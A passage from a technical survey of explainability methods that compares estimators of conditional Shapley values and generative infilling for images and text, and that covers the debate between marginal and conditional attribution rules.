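Many features, such as income, are far from normally distributed. Aas and colleagues also proposed a Gaussian copula, which assumes normality only in how the features depend on one another. It replaces each value with the standard normal value at the same percentile, so an income at the 90th percentile becomes 1.28. It then samples from the Gaussian formula above and converts the results back to the original scale by rank, so the sampled incomes have the same skewed distribution as those in the data. Like the Gaussian model and the nearby-row method, it needs numerical features, so categories such as occupation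 must first be encoded as numbers.

**Conditional inference trees.** This method grows a decision tree that uses the kept features to split the training rows into groups with similar withheld values. It then finds the group that $x$ belongs to and samples the withheld values from the rows in that group. It can handle categorical features but needs a separate tree for every subset of kept features.

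A variational autoencoder is a neural network that learns to encode each row as a short random code and to reconstruct the row from it. Frye and colleagues used one to sample withheld features, and Olsen and others later extended the approach with a variant called VAEAC. During training, VAEAC hides random features and learns their distribution given the rest, so one network can handle every subset of withheld features. It also accepts categorical features.

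### Why regression gives the same value

A regression model can estimate $v(S)$ without modelling the withheld features. It is trained with squared error as the loss to predict the classifier's output on each complete training row from only the features in $S$. Its prediction for $x_S$ is the estimate of $v(S)$.

To see why, fix the kept values $x_S$ and let $m = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$ be the value we want. If the regression predicts $c$, its error on a case is $f(X) - c = (f(X) - m) + (m - c)$. Squaring this and averaging over the cases that share $x_S$ gives

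$$\mathbb{E}[(f(X) - c)^2 \mid x_S] = \mathbb{E}[(f(X) - m)^2 \mid x_S] + (m - c)^2.$$

The cross term $2(m - c)\,\mathbb{E}[f(X) - m \mid x_S]$ is zero because $f(X) - m$ has an average of zero given $x_S$. The prediction $c$ affects only the last term, which is smallest when $c = m$. The best possible regression therefore returns the conditional expectation.

In the two-feature example, suppose the regression is given only $x_2 = 1$. Predicting 0.5 gives an average squared error of 0.25. Predicting 0.8 gives 0.16, the lowest possible.

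Each subset needs its own regression, which has to be flexible enough to find this optimum. The advantage is that the classifier runs only on real training rows. A surrogate model, a single regression for all subsets, avoids the repeated fitting but has a harder task to learn.

The same identity provides a way to compare estimators on real data, where the correct $v(S)$ is unknown. If $\hat v(S)$ is an estimate, then averaging over cases gives

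$$\mathbb{E}[(f(X) - \hat v(S))^2] = \mathbb{E}[(f(X) - v(S))^2] + \mathbb{E}[(v(S) - \hat v(S))^2].$$

The left side is measurable, and the first term on the right is the same for every estimator, so a lower score means the estimate is closer to the truth. The first term's size is unknown, so the score can rank estimators but cannot measure how close any of them is to the correct values.

### Which estimators were most accurate

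Olsen and colleagues began with simulated data, for which they could compute the correct Shapley values. They drew eight features from a multivariate normal distribution and varied the correlation between neighbouring features from 0 to 0.9. The models they explained ranged from a linear model to models with curved effects and interactions between features. In each experiment, they used 1,000 training rows, explained 250 predictions and measured the average absolute error in the Shapley values.

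With independent features, the marginal rule was among the best methods, as expected. It became less accurate as the correlation rose and was often the worst at a correlation of 0.9. The Gaussian and copula methods were the most accurate in most settings with correlated features. At low and moderate correlations, the trees and VAEAC were usually next best, while separate regressions caught up as the correlation increased. For a plain linear model, a separate linear regression for each subset was the most accurate method, but it fell far behind once the model contained interactions.

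The Gaussian methods had an advantage because they assumed the same distribution that had generated the data. When Olsen and colleagues repeated the experiments with the skewed, heavy-tailed Burr distribution, a method that assumed Burr data performed best. VAEAC was generally second, and the Gaussian method did worse. With only 100 training rows, the marginal rule became more competitive because there was too little data to learn the correlations well.

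The researchers then explained models trained on four public datasets: the age of abalone (a kind of shellfish), the progression of diabetes, the quality of red wine, and whether an adult earns more than $50,000 a year. The scores below are the average squared errors from the identity above, so lower is better:

| Estimator | Abalone | Diabetes | Red wine | Adult income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal rule | 8.679 | 0.196 | 0.145 | 0.041 |
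| Nearby rows | 1.540 | 0.143 | 0.088 | – |
| Gaussian | 1.349 | 0.127 | 0.118 | – |
| Gaussian copula | 1.223 | 0.127 | 0.107 | – |
| Conditional trees | 1.393 | 0.158 | 0.102 | – |
| VAEAC | 1.182 | 0.128 | 0.093 | 0.027 |
| Separate linear regressions | 1.684 | 0.126 | 0.146 | 0.043 |
| Separate projection pursuit regressions | 1.169 | 0.126 | 0.129 | 0.032 |
| Separate random forests | 1.239 | 0.143 | 0.071 | 0.027 |
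| Separate CatBoost models | 1.190 | 0.135 | 0.082 | 0.026 |

(The abalone column leaves out the animals' sex, so that every method could run. Projection pursuit regression adds up smooth curves, each fitted to a weighted sum of the features. CatBoost combines many decision trees.)

In every column, a regression of the same type as the model being explained has the best score or ties for it. The abalone model was a projection pursuit regression, the diabetes model was linear, the wine model was a random forest and the income model was CatBoost. The matching regression was clearly ahead only on the wine data. On the abalone data, a single neural network used for all subsets also scored 1.169. Three types of regression tied on the diabetes data, and on the income data random forests and VAEAC were only 0.001 behind. Olsen and colleagues therefore recommend matching the regression to the model.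 They tuned the settings of most regressions but not those of the sampling methods, which gave the regressions some advantage.

The marginal rule's score on the abalone data is about seven times the best score. The continuous features there have an average correlation of 0.89, so treating them as independent is badly wrong.

Computing time also differs greatly. In one simulation, the Gaussian method ran the model nearly 16 million times to explain 250 predictions, which took 37 minutes. Separate projection pursuit regressions needed under two minutes of training and then explained all 250 in less than a second. But the income data has 14 features, which give 16,382 subsets, and the CatBoost regressions took 35 days of processor time. VAEAC took less than six days and came within 0.001 of their score. VAEAC's samples can also be reused for any other model trained on the same data, whereas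 the regressions apply only to the model whose outputs they predict.

### Regression without retraining

In *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, Olsen and Christensen (February 2026) tried to avoid fitting thousands of regressions. They used TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on more than 100 million synthetic tables. TabPFN takes a table of examples and a set of new rows as a single input and predicts the new rows' outcomes without further training. To estimate $v(S)$, Olsen and Christensen give it the kept columns of the training rows and the outputs of the model being explained for those rows.

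The TabPFN evaluation used the same datasets, models and train-test splits as the 2023 comparison. TabPFN had the best score on the abalone data, 1.135 compared with the previous best of 1.169. On the diabetes data it scored 0.125 against 0.126, effectively a tie. On the abalone data with sex included, it improved on VAEAC by about 3% and took four minutes instead of nearly 12 hours, though only TabPFN ran on a graphics processor.

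TabPFN did worse on the other two datasets, where the models consist of decision trees. It did best with smooth models, whereas the output of tree-based models changes in sudden jumps. On the income data the gap was small. TabPFN scored 0.029 against CatBoost's 0.026, and took three days instead of 35.

On the wine data, the versions of TabPFN scored between 0.129 and 0.145, compared with 0.071 for random forests. Its error was about twice the lowest, and its worst version did no better than the marginal rule, although Olsen and Christensen describe TabPFN as only slightly worse on these datasets. Every score includes the same unknown constant, so the true relative gap is larger.

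TabPFN also performed poorly when used as one model for all subsets. The simplest approach is to supply the full table of examples and mark the withheld features of the new rows as missing. On the abalone data, one version scored 5.07 this way, worse than the 1.14 it scored when given only the kept columns. Olsen and Christensen suspect the cause is that TabPFN's synthetic training tables rarely had whole columns missing. Adding examples with the same features missing brought the abalone scores close to those of separate predictions, but took much longer.

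### Errors from sparse data and errors from assumptions

Zhao and colleagues divide the error of any such estimator into two parts. Let $v$ be the correct conditional value function, $\hat v_N$ the estimate from $N$ rows, and $\hat v_\infty$ the estimate that the same method would reach with unlimited data. Then

$$\phi(\hat v_N) - \phi(v) = \bigl[\phi(\hat v_N) - \phi(\hat v_\infty)\bigr] + \bigl[\phi(\hat v_\infty) - \phi(v)\bigr].$$

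The first bracket is the error from having too little data, called observation bias. The second, structural bias, comes from the method's assumptions and remains however much data there is. Exact matching has no structural bias, but its observation bias can be severe, as the example with 100 rows showed. A fixed baseline requires no estimation, so it has no observation bias, but its structural bias can be severe. Reducing one error often increases the other. For example, a wider bandwidth in the nearby-row method draws on more data but includes rows less like $x$.

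In one example of structural bias, two features record the same quantity in different units, so that $x_1 = 2x_2$. The models $10x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 + 19x_2$ then always give the same output, $21x_2$. If both features average zero, the marginal rule gives them scores of (20, 1) in the first model and (2, 19) in the second at the input (2, 1), where the output is 21. Under the conditional rule, either feature determines the other, so $v(\{1\}) = v(\{2\}) = 21$ and each feature gets 10.5 in both models.

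The marginal scores are wrong only if the goal was to compute conditional scores. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (Gnasso, 2026) treats the two rules as estimating different quantities, neither of which is always preferable.

Zhao and colleagues looked for both kinds of error in models of bicycle rentals and personal income. To see how far the simpler rules depart from the data, they trained a classifier to distinguish real rows from rows filled in by the uniform rule, and then applied it to the output of every rule. These are the shares of filled-in rows that it flagged as unlike the data:

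| Removal rule | Bicycle rentals | Personal income |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 87% | 90% |
| Product of marginals | 76% | 69% |
| Fixed baseline | 67% | 76% |
| Marginal | 54% | 45% |

The exact shares depend on the classifier and the threshold for flagging a row. Still, the marginal rule stayed closest to the data on both datasets, yet about half of its rows looked unrealistic.

The income data also recorded working time twice, in hours and in minutes per week. The simpler rules gave all the credit to hours. A neural network trained to estimate the conditional values credited both columns, but unequally, even though their information was identical. According to Zhao and colleagues, the network therefore also had some structural bias. However, imperfect training would produce a similar split.

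The network needed far more data than the simpler rules. The marginal scores stabilised at about 1,000 rows, whereas on the income data the network's scores were still changing noticeably at 10,000. Zhao and colleagues also tested the network by adding a column of pure noise whose values were near 0 in 99.9% of rows and near 10 in the rest. Only about 15 to 30 training rows had the unusual values, and the network gave the noise a high score whenever the row being explained had one. Even a large dataset can therefore be too sparse around unusual cases, which are often the ones people want explained.

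Confidence intervals can show the error from limited data. Gnasso derives them for a measure of each feature's importance across the whole dataset, which uses the value function

$$V(S) = -\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(X) - v(S))^2\bigr].$$

$V$ measures how well the kept features predict the model's output. In the two-feature example, $V$ is −0.25 with no features kept, −0.16 with only the second and 0 with only the first, so the Shapley values are 0.205 for the first feature and 0.045 for the second.

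Estimating $v(S)$ from a limited number of random draws makes the squared error too large on average, because the noise in the estimate is squared too. Gnasso splits the draws into two independent halves, computes $f(x) - \hat v(S)$ from each, and multiplies the results. Because the halves are independent, their noise cancels out on average.

In 100 simulated datasets of 500 rows, the 95% intervals contained the correct value between 91% and 96% of the time, depending on the feature. However, the features were independent, so the simulation did not test the intervals on dependent features, which make the conditional rule difficult.

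The intervals also don't account for structural bias. If the method assumes a Gaussian copula and the real dependence has another form, the interval is centred on the value that the wrong copula implies, and more data narrows the interval without correcting its centre. Gnasso proves that this bias is at most a constant times the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true copula and the closest one the method allows. With real data the true copula is unknown, so this bound is unknown too.

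## Filling gaps in images and text with generative models

The estimators in the previous section suit tables with about a dozen columns. Matching rows or fitting a separate regression for every subset is impractical for a photograph, which has far too many values. For images and text, researchers draw the withheld values from a generative model that has learned to complete a picture or a sentence from the part it receives. This applies the conditional rule with the generator's distribution, $p_G(\,\cdot \mid x_S)$, in place of the true one. Many image generators return only one completion, so the classifier's output on that completion replaces the average.

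### Predicting a patch from its surroundings

Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, made conditional sampling practical for photographs with two simplifications. A pixel depends mostly on its close neighbours, and that dependence is the same everywhere in the picture, so one small model of image patches is enough. Their method, prediction difference analysis, typically works as follows:

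1. Take a patch of 10 by 10 pixels and a larger patch of 14 by 14 pixels that contains it.
2. Sample new content for the inner patch from a multivariate normal distribution, given the other pixels in the larger patch.
3. Run the classifier on the altered image, repeat for ten samples, and average the class probabilities.
4. Convert the original probability and the average to log odds, $\log_2\bigl(p/(1-p)\bigr)$, and subtract. The difference is the patch's score.
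5. Repeat for every position of the patch, and give each pixel the average score of the patches that contain it.

For comparison, Zintgraf and colleagues also filled patches with pixels from the same position in other photographs, which is a marginal draw. The conditional maps concentrated more on the object. In a picture of a saxophone, the marginal map gave high scores to pixels that were easy to predict from their neighbours. The comparison is based on selected examples. The method took 20 to 70 minutes per image, depending on the network.

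When a generative model fills the gaps, a pixel scores highly only if it matters to the classifier and is hard to predict from its neighbours. Zintgraf and colleagues treat predictable pixels as redundant and count their lower scores as an improvement. For text, the same effect later became the main objection to generative filling.

### Searching for a small set of pixels

Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, used a generative adversarial network that can fill large, irregular gaps. Their method, FIDO, searches for a whole set of pixels at once. It can look for the smallest region whose replacement destroys the prediction (deletion), or for the smallest region that sustains the prediction when the generator supplies everything else (preservation). The search for a preserving region has four steps:

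1. Give every pixel a probability of 0.5 of being kept.
2. Draw a batch of random masks from these probabilities, and let the generator fill the hidden pixels.
3. Run the classifier on the filled images and compute the loss $\mathbb{E}\,[-s + \lambda |S|]$, where $s$ is the log odds of the class, $|S|$ is the number of kept pixels and $\lambda$ is the price of keeping one.
4. Adjust the probabilities to reduce the loss, and repeat for 300 batches. The final probabilities are the attribution map.

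This takes about a minute per image, but it requires a classifier with gradients.

Generated fills led to more compact maps. One test crops the photograph to the highlighted area, enlarges the crop, and compares the class probability with the size of the crop. Lower scores are better, and FIDO scored −0.021 with the adversarial network, compared with 0.728 to 0.836 with random colours, a blur or the mean colour. However, the adversarial network did worst at locating the labelled object, with an error of 57.0% compared with 50.8% to 53.1% for the simple fills. Chang and colleagues argue that a map of only the necessary pixels need not match a large box around the object. In one photograph of a fish, for example, the map highlighted parts of the surrounding net.

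They preferred preservation because the deletion maps contained more stray marks. They suggested that this happens because a classifier with 1,000 classes offers many easy ways to lower one class's score and few ways to raise it.

### Inpainting versions of occlusion and LIME

Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, came to the opposite conclusion about deletion and preservation. They tested a similar generator on 50 photographs of birds. It produced plausible background when it replaced the bird, but put feathers and beaks into the scenery when it had to generate the background from the bird alone. The generator had been trained to fill holes in scenes, whereas a preservation search requires it to build a scene around an object. The search therefore runs the classifier on unrealistic images, which the generator was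 supposed to prevent.

Agarwal and Nguyen then changed the filler in existing methods. Occlusion still slides a patch across the image and LIME still hides random superpixels, but an inpainting network fills the gaps instead of grey. They did the same with a simplified version of Meaningful Perturbation, which searches for a small region to blur so that the class probability falls. These are the results on 2,000 ImageNet photographs, where lower is better for both measures:

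| Method | Localisation error, original filler | Localisation error, inpainted | Deletion score, original filler | Deletion score, inpainted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 41.9% | 39.0% | 0.200 | 0.177 |
| LIME | 28.1% | 26.6% | 0.136 | 0.117 |
| Simplified Meaningful Perturbation | 24.4% | 24.0% | 0.153 | 0.131 |

The deletion test set pixels to zero instead of inpainting them, so it gave the new versions no obvious advantage. Their gains are modest. Drawing a box around the whole image, which needs no attribution map, gives a localisation error of 39.7%, and occlusion with inpainting barely improves on that.

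Some of the improvement comes from removing the grey areas, which themselves affect the classifier's output. For about a fifth of LIME's partly grey images, the most likely label was "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" or "hen-of-the-woods", a fungus. Large grey patches outside the box around the object changed the class probability by 0.09 on average, compared with 0.04 for inpainted patches.

However, a more realistic fill does not necessarily remove more information about the object. Agarwal and Nguyen replaced the bird in 1,000 photographs and used a second classifier to identify the species. It was still right for 26.4% of the blurred images, 13.3% of the grey ones and 8.9% of the inpainted ones, but for only 4.4% of those filled with random noise, which looked the least natural. Some of the correct answers for inpainted images may come from the habitat, which the inpainter extends into the gap.

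### Steering the fill towards the second choice

In April 2025, Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025), in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, used generated fills to judge attribution maps that other methods had produced. A classifier often changes its answer when someone deletes or blurs random pixels, even if most of the picture remains visible. A test that counts every change of answer therefore rewards maps for accidents. Their metric counts only a change to the classifier's second choice:

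1. Divide the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and mask the 10% that the map ranks highest.
2. Fill the gap with Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text, using the name of the second-choice class as the prompt.
3. Run the classifier on the result. The score is 0 unless the former second choice is now its top answer.
4. If it is, compute a new attribution map for that class. The score is the share of its top-ranked area that lies either in the filled region or in the area that already ranked highest for that class in the original image.
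5. Repeat with larger masks, up to 50% of the image, and average each mask size over many images.

If a classifier labels a dog a beagle and ranks basset hound second, the prompt is "basset hound". A good attribution map should mark the parts that have to change for the beagle to become a basset hound.

The limit is 50% because, with larger gaps, Stable Diffusion often reaches the target class by adding another object. For example, a new basset hound in an empty corner could change the classifier's prediction even if the attribution map had missed every feature that made the original dog a beagle.

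A conditional draw depends only on the kept pixels, but here the generator also receives a prompt naming the class it should produce. The fill is therefore closer to the rival-class baselines of *GANMEX* than to an estimate of what the gap contained. The prompt also limits the test to classes that Stable Diffusion can draw. Cohen and colleagues generated 20 images for each class name and kept the class if the classifier recognised at least half of them. That left 661 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes for two of the networks and 704 for a third.

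They judged the metric by how far it separated real attribution methods from random maps, on a scale from 0 to 1. On the network VGG, filling with a generative model gave an average separation of 0.55, compared with 0.42 for blurring, 0.18 for deleting pixels and 0.10 for the mean colour. On a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, blurring did slightly better than the generative model, at 0.59 against 0.57.

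Step 4 accounts for part of this separation. If the mask covers 10% of the image and a random map changes every time, at most about 19% of the map's top-ranked area will fall in the required places, so random maps score badly even when the fill succeeds. The step also uses the attribution method under test to check that method's own result.

The new metric changed the ranking of methods. For convolutional networks, SmoothGrad ranked first on the older tests, while Grad-CAM or FullGrad, which both use the network's internal gradients, ranked first on the new one. Where the rankings differed, 22 people overwhelmingly preferred the map that the new metric ranked first. This is good evidence that the maps it ranks first look sensible to people, but people cannot see which pixels the classifier used.

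### Replacing words with a language model

Generative filling suits text well, because language models learn by predicting missing words. BERT, for example, trained on sentences with some words hidden, and it assigns a probability to each of about 30,000 candidates for a gap. A program can therefore compute the average over the candidates directly, without drawing samples. If $x_{-i}$ is the sentence without word $i$, then

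$$v(D \setminus \{i\}) = \sum_w p_G(w \mid x_{-i})\, f(x_{-i}, w).$$

Harbecke and Alt (2020), in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, subtract this average from $f(x)$ to get the word's score. They call the method OLM, for occlusion and language modelling. They warn that a language model can produce sentences that are grammatical but make no sense for the task, and sometimes ones that are ungrammatical. A longer account, *Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (2021), adds a second measure, OLM-S, which is the standard deviation of the classifier's outputs over the candidates.

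*Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020) uses the same average but subtracts log odds, as Zintgraf and colleagues did for images. In one example, a classifier gives "It's also, clearly, great fun" a 0.979 probability of being positive. Replacing the second comma with a padding symbol lowers this to 0.890, so the comma appears to matter. Replacing it with "a" barely changes the probability, to 0.977. Replacing it with "not" lowers the probability to 0.457, but BERT gives "not" only a 0.002 probability of appearing in that position, so it hardly affects the average.

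Running the classifier for every candidate would be slow, so Kim and colleagues skip words with a probability below 0.00001. This cuts the average number of runs per word from 30,522 to 791 and leaves the scores almost unchanged. On film reviews, words that people had labelled neutral got an average score of 0.053, compared with 0.175 when a padding symbol replaced them.

The language model also affects the scores. After further training on film reviews, BERT became better at predicting words such as "film" and "movie". In one pair of examples, the score for "film" fell from 0.256 to 0.007 and the score for "movie" from 0.631 to 0.321, although the classifier had not changed.

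An invented example shows the calculation. Suppose a classifier rates "The acting is superb" as positive with a probability of 0.98, and the language model offers four candidates for the last word:

| Last word | Language model's probability | Classifier's probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| excellent | 0.30 | 0.97 |
| uneven | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| poor | 0.10 | 0.04 |

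The weighted average is 0.815, so OLM gives "superb" a score of 0.98 − 0.815 = 0.165. The score is about 3.5 in log odds, and OLM-S is 0.33. If the classifier's output for "The acting is" were 0.55, deleting the word would give it a score of 0.43. "Superb" is the only word in the sentence that expresses an opinion, but 80% of the time the language model fills its place with the same word or a near-synonym.

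### Words that the language model restores

The size of this effect follows from the formula. Let $q$ be the language model's probability for the original word, and let $m$ be the classifier's average output over the other candidates. The score is then

$$f(x) - \bigl[q f(x) + (1 - q)m\bigr] = (1 - q)\bigl(f(x) - m\bigr).$$

The first factor shrinks when the language model restores the exact word, and the second shrinks when it suggests near-synonyms, because they bring $m$ closer to $f(x)$. In the example, $q = 0.5$ and $m = 0.65$, so the score is 0.5 × 0.33 = 0.165. If the language model were certain of the original word, the score would be zero for any classifier.

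In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) hid one word at a time and measured how often BERT's first guess was the original word. It was right 49% of the time in film reviews, 59% in pairs of sentences whose logical relation a classifier has to judge, and 65% in longer reading-comprehension passages. BERT gave its correct guesses an average probability of between 0.81 and 0.86. They conclude that a probability of 0.81 limits the word's attribution score to 0.19.

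Under the formula, that limit holds for a difference in probabilities but not for the log odds that input marginalisation uses. If the classifier's output is 0.999 and every other candidate would reduce it to 0, the average is about 0.81. The probability falls by only 0.19, but the log odds fall by nearly 8. The objection is strongest for words that BERT predicts with near certainty. In "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff", it gives "hot" a probability of 0.9997.

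Pham and colleagues also replaced the weights in the classifier's last layer with random ones. The scores for "hot", "air" and "balloons" stayed near zero through three such changes, so they were uninformative about the classifier. Across the film reviews, 62% of the scores from input marginalisation changed sign after randomisation, compared with 71% of the scores from deleting each word.

Kim and colleagues reported that input marginalisation beat fixed replacements, but both the method and their test used BERT to replace words. Pham and colleagues reproduced that result, then repeated the test by deleting words instead. Input marginalisation went from best to worst of four methods, and the method that deletes words went from worst to best, so each test favoured the method that removed words the same way the test did.

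They then retrained the classifier on reviews without the highest-scoring words, where lower accuracy means that the removed words were more useful. Deletion did significantly better in one of six comparisons, and the other five showed no clear difference. This is too little evidence to call deletion better, but it weakens the claim that realistic replacements improve the scores of single words.

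### Realistic fills and returning evidence

Image generators can restore evidence too. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) consider a classifier that recognises an animal by the snow behind it. A good attribution map highlights the snow, but the inpainter replaces it with more snow because the rest of the picture shows a winter scene. The output barely changes, so the correct map scores badly on a deletion test. Removing the animal makes the problem worse, because the inpainter fills its outline with snow as well.

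A better generator would not solve this, because snow is the most probable content for a gap in a snowy field, and even an exact draw from the conditional distribution would usually restore it. Picard and colleagues conclude that a filler for such tests should not depend on the image. They construct one synthetic image for each classifier, optimised so that the features entering the classifier's last layer are close to zero.

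Part of the problem comes from removing one feature at a time. In the two-feature example, occlusion with conditional draws gives the first feature a score of only $1 - v(\{2\}) = 0.2$, although it alone determines the output. Its Shapley value is 0.35, because the Shapley formula also includes the case where the second feature is absent and cannot be used to predict the first. In the same way, "hot" is much harder to predict when "air" and "balloons" are also removed.

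Realistic fills can also help more when the gaps are larger. Deleting one word lowered the accuracy of Pham and colleagues' classifiers by only 1 to 5 percentage points, so filling the gap with BERT could recover little. LIME removes about half the words at once, which lowered accuracy by 16 to 26 points. When BERT filled those gaps, LIME's scores did better in every retraining comparison. For example, after the top 30% of words were removed, accuracy fell to 70.8%, compared with 77.5% for the original LIME. However, the scores agreed slightly less with the words that people had highlighted.

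But the larger the gap, the more new content the generator has to produce, and that content can change the prediction for reasons unrelated to what is missing. The feathers in the scenery and the extra objects from Stable Diffusion both appeared when the generator had a large part of the image to fill. Someone who uses generated fills can at least measure both problems by recording how often the fill restores the original content and checking a sample of the filled inputs for things that were not in the original.

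## Whether attributions should follow the model or the data

The marginal and conditional rules disagree most clearly when one feature duplicates another. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ each equal 0 or 1 with probability 0.5 and always match, like two sensors that record the same event. One model returns $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, and another returns $g(x_1, x_2) = x_2$. The two models give the same output on all real data.

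For the input (1, 1), both rules give $v(\emptyset) = 0.5$ and $v(\{1,2\}) = 1$. In the model $f$, keeping only the first feature gives 1 under either rule. Keeping only the second gives 0.5 under the marginal rule but 1 under the conditional rule, because every case with $x_2 = 1$ also has $x_1 = 1$. The same reasoning applies to $g$ with the features swapped, so the attributions are:

| Rule | $f = x_1$ | $g = x_2$ |
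|---|---|---|
| Marginal | (0.5, 0) | (0, 0.5) |
| Conditional | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.25) |

Supporters of the marginal rule like that it identifies which input each model uses. If the first sensor broke and sent only zeros, $f$ would fail and $g$ would keep working, but the conditional attributions do not show this difference.

Supporters of the conditional rule see no reason to explain two models differently when both models give the same output for every real case. Suppose the first column records an applicant's sex and the second matches it exactly. Then the outputs of $g$ differ between men and women just as much as those of $f$, but the marginal rule gives sex a score of zero for $g$.

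### Credit for features the model never uses

Sundararajan and Najmi object to the conditional rule because it can credit a feature that the model does not use. In one of their examples, the model squares the second feature and does not use the first. The rule gives both features equal scores for the input (5, 5), which shares no values with any other case.

The same thing happened with their diabetes model, where the conditional rule gave non-zero scores to the seven measurements the model did not use. Sundararajan and Najmi warn that someone checking a model for fairness could wrongly conclude that it relies on a feature its developers excluded.

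Conditional scores can also move in the opposite direction to the model's output. One example is the model $f = 100x_1 + x_2$ with three equally likely cases, (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Raising $x_2$ from 0 to 1 always raises the output by 1, but when $x_1 = 1$ it lowers the score of $x_2$ from 16.1 to −7.9. The score falls because $x_2 = 0$ is a sign of a high output in these data, where it occurs only alongside $x_1 = 1$.

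Another, weaker complaint about conditional scores is that the scores for a sum of two models need not equal the sum of the two models' scores. In the example behind this complaint, one model's scores are calculated using only the first feature, the other's using only the second, and their sum's using both. If all three calculations include both features, the scores add up.

Sundararajan and Najmi prefer Baseline Shapley, which avoids these problems because it does not depend on how the features are distributed. They also fault the marginal rule for giving different scores to features that play identical roles. Suppose the model adds two independent features, each equal to 1 or 2, and the first equals 2 in 90% of cases and the second in 50%. For the input (2, 2), the marginal rule gives them scores of 0.1 and 0.5. Janzing and colleagues see nothing wrong with this, since the value farther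 from its average contributes more to an unusual output. With a baseline of (1, 1), Baseline Shapley would give each feature 1, but it would compare the input with one chosen case instead of with the population.

### Removing an input as an intervention

Janzing and colleagues defend the marginal rule by distinguishing between observing a value and setting it. A falling barometer is a sign of rain, but pushing its needle down does not make rain more likely. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_1 = x_1]$ is the average of $Y$ among cases where $X_1$ happens to equal $x_1$, and $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_1 = x_1)]$ is its average when someone sets $X_1$ to $x_1$.

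They then separate a person's real features from the numbers that reach the program. The two are normally equal, but someone could overwrite the income in a loan application without changing the applicant's income, or anything else about the applicant. The other inputs would keep their usual joint distribution, so

$$\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)] = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})],$$

which is the marginal rule. The argument needs only one causal fact, that a program's inputs cause its output. Nobody has to know how income and education affect each other.

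Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, contrast this causal argument for the marginal rule with Lundberg and Lee's reason for using it, which was to save computation. If Janzing and colleagues are right, Lundberg and Lee's shortcut is the correct rule, and more accurate estimates of the conditional distribution make SHAP worse.

Their experiments add little to the argument. The marginal attributions came much closer to the correct scores than the conditional ones did. But the models were linear, and the correct scores were defined by the same formula that the marginal rule gives for linear models, so the conditional rule could not have done better.

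The argument is sound for anyone who wants to know how the program responds when its inputs change, but some people who ask for an explanation may want to know something else.

### Models that differ only outside the data

In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) reply that the marginal rule depends on how a model behaves on inputs that never occur, as it did for the removals company's two models. They show that this problem arises whenever features obey an exact constraint. The copied features always satisfy $x_1 - x_2 = 0$, so adding this difference to $g$ gives $f$ without changing the output for any real case. The marginal attributions then depend on which of the two models training happened to produce.

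Someone could exploit this to hide discrimination. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The new network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of people. Its marginal score for sex, averaged over the data, was zero, but the conditional scores were similar for both networks.

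The marginal score is misleading here if a reader takes it to mean that the network now treats men and women alike. But a developer could not tell from the conditional scores whether the extra training had stopped the network from reading the sex column. An auditor could reasonably want to know both whether the network reads that column and whether it treats men and women alike.

A second experiment tested explanations of outliers. Each normal row contained 20 noisy readings of a hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the 1% of rows that were outliers, the first five readings followed the opposite value. The detector identified every outlier, so Frye and colleagues expected those five readings to get the five highest scores. The conditional rule failed this test far less often than the marginal rule, which failed for about a quarter of outliers when the readings had little noise and for two-thirds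 when they had the most.

The marginal rule did badly because it mixes rows. Pasting readings from a 0 row into a 1 row creates a new outlier, so the detector flags the result even when the five odd readings are absent. The test bases its correct answer on how the researchers generated the data, and this favours the conditional rule. Even so, someone who asks why the detector flagged a row presumably wants to know about those five readings.

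Frye and colleagues also show that when a model predicts well, the conditional rule measures how useful each feature is for predicting the outcome. They trained a random forest to predict whether people had used LSD from their use of ten other drugs. They then trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of those drugs and computed Shapley values from the forests' accuracy. These values agreed with the average conditional attributions for the original forest.

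### Choosing the rule by its purpose

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right rule depends on the purpose of the explanation. They recommend the marginal rule for explanations that should be "true to the model" and the conditional rule for those that should be "true to the data".

Much of the literature calls the marginal rule "interventional" and the conditional rule "observational". The names are easy to mix up. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), for example, lists Frye's work under the interventional approach. It still describes the choice between the two rules as "a source of controversy".

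Chen and colleagues' case for the marginal rule uses a logistic regression that they trained to predict default on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. For each applicant, they ranked the features by attribution and replaced up to ten of them, one after another, with their average values. The predicted log odds of default fell much further with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one.

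That result was certain in advance because the log odds in a logistic regression are linear in the features, so a feature's marginal score equals the fall in the log odds when the feature moves to its average. The test also assumes that applicants can change one feature at a time, but someone who pays off a debt also changes their debt-to-income ratio.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the conditional rule with a search for genes that affect how a cancer responds to a drug. They took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a response that depended on 40 of them. They then fitted a lasso, a form of linear regression that tends to pick one feature from a correlated group and drop the others. Ranking the genes by conditional scores recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal scores, because the conditional rule also credits genes that the lasso dropped.

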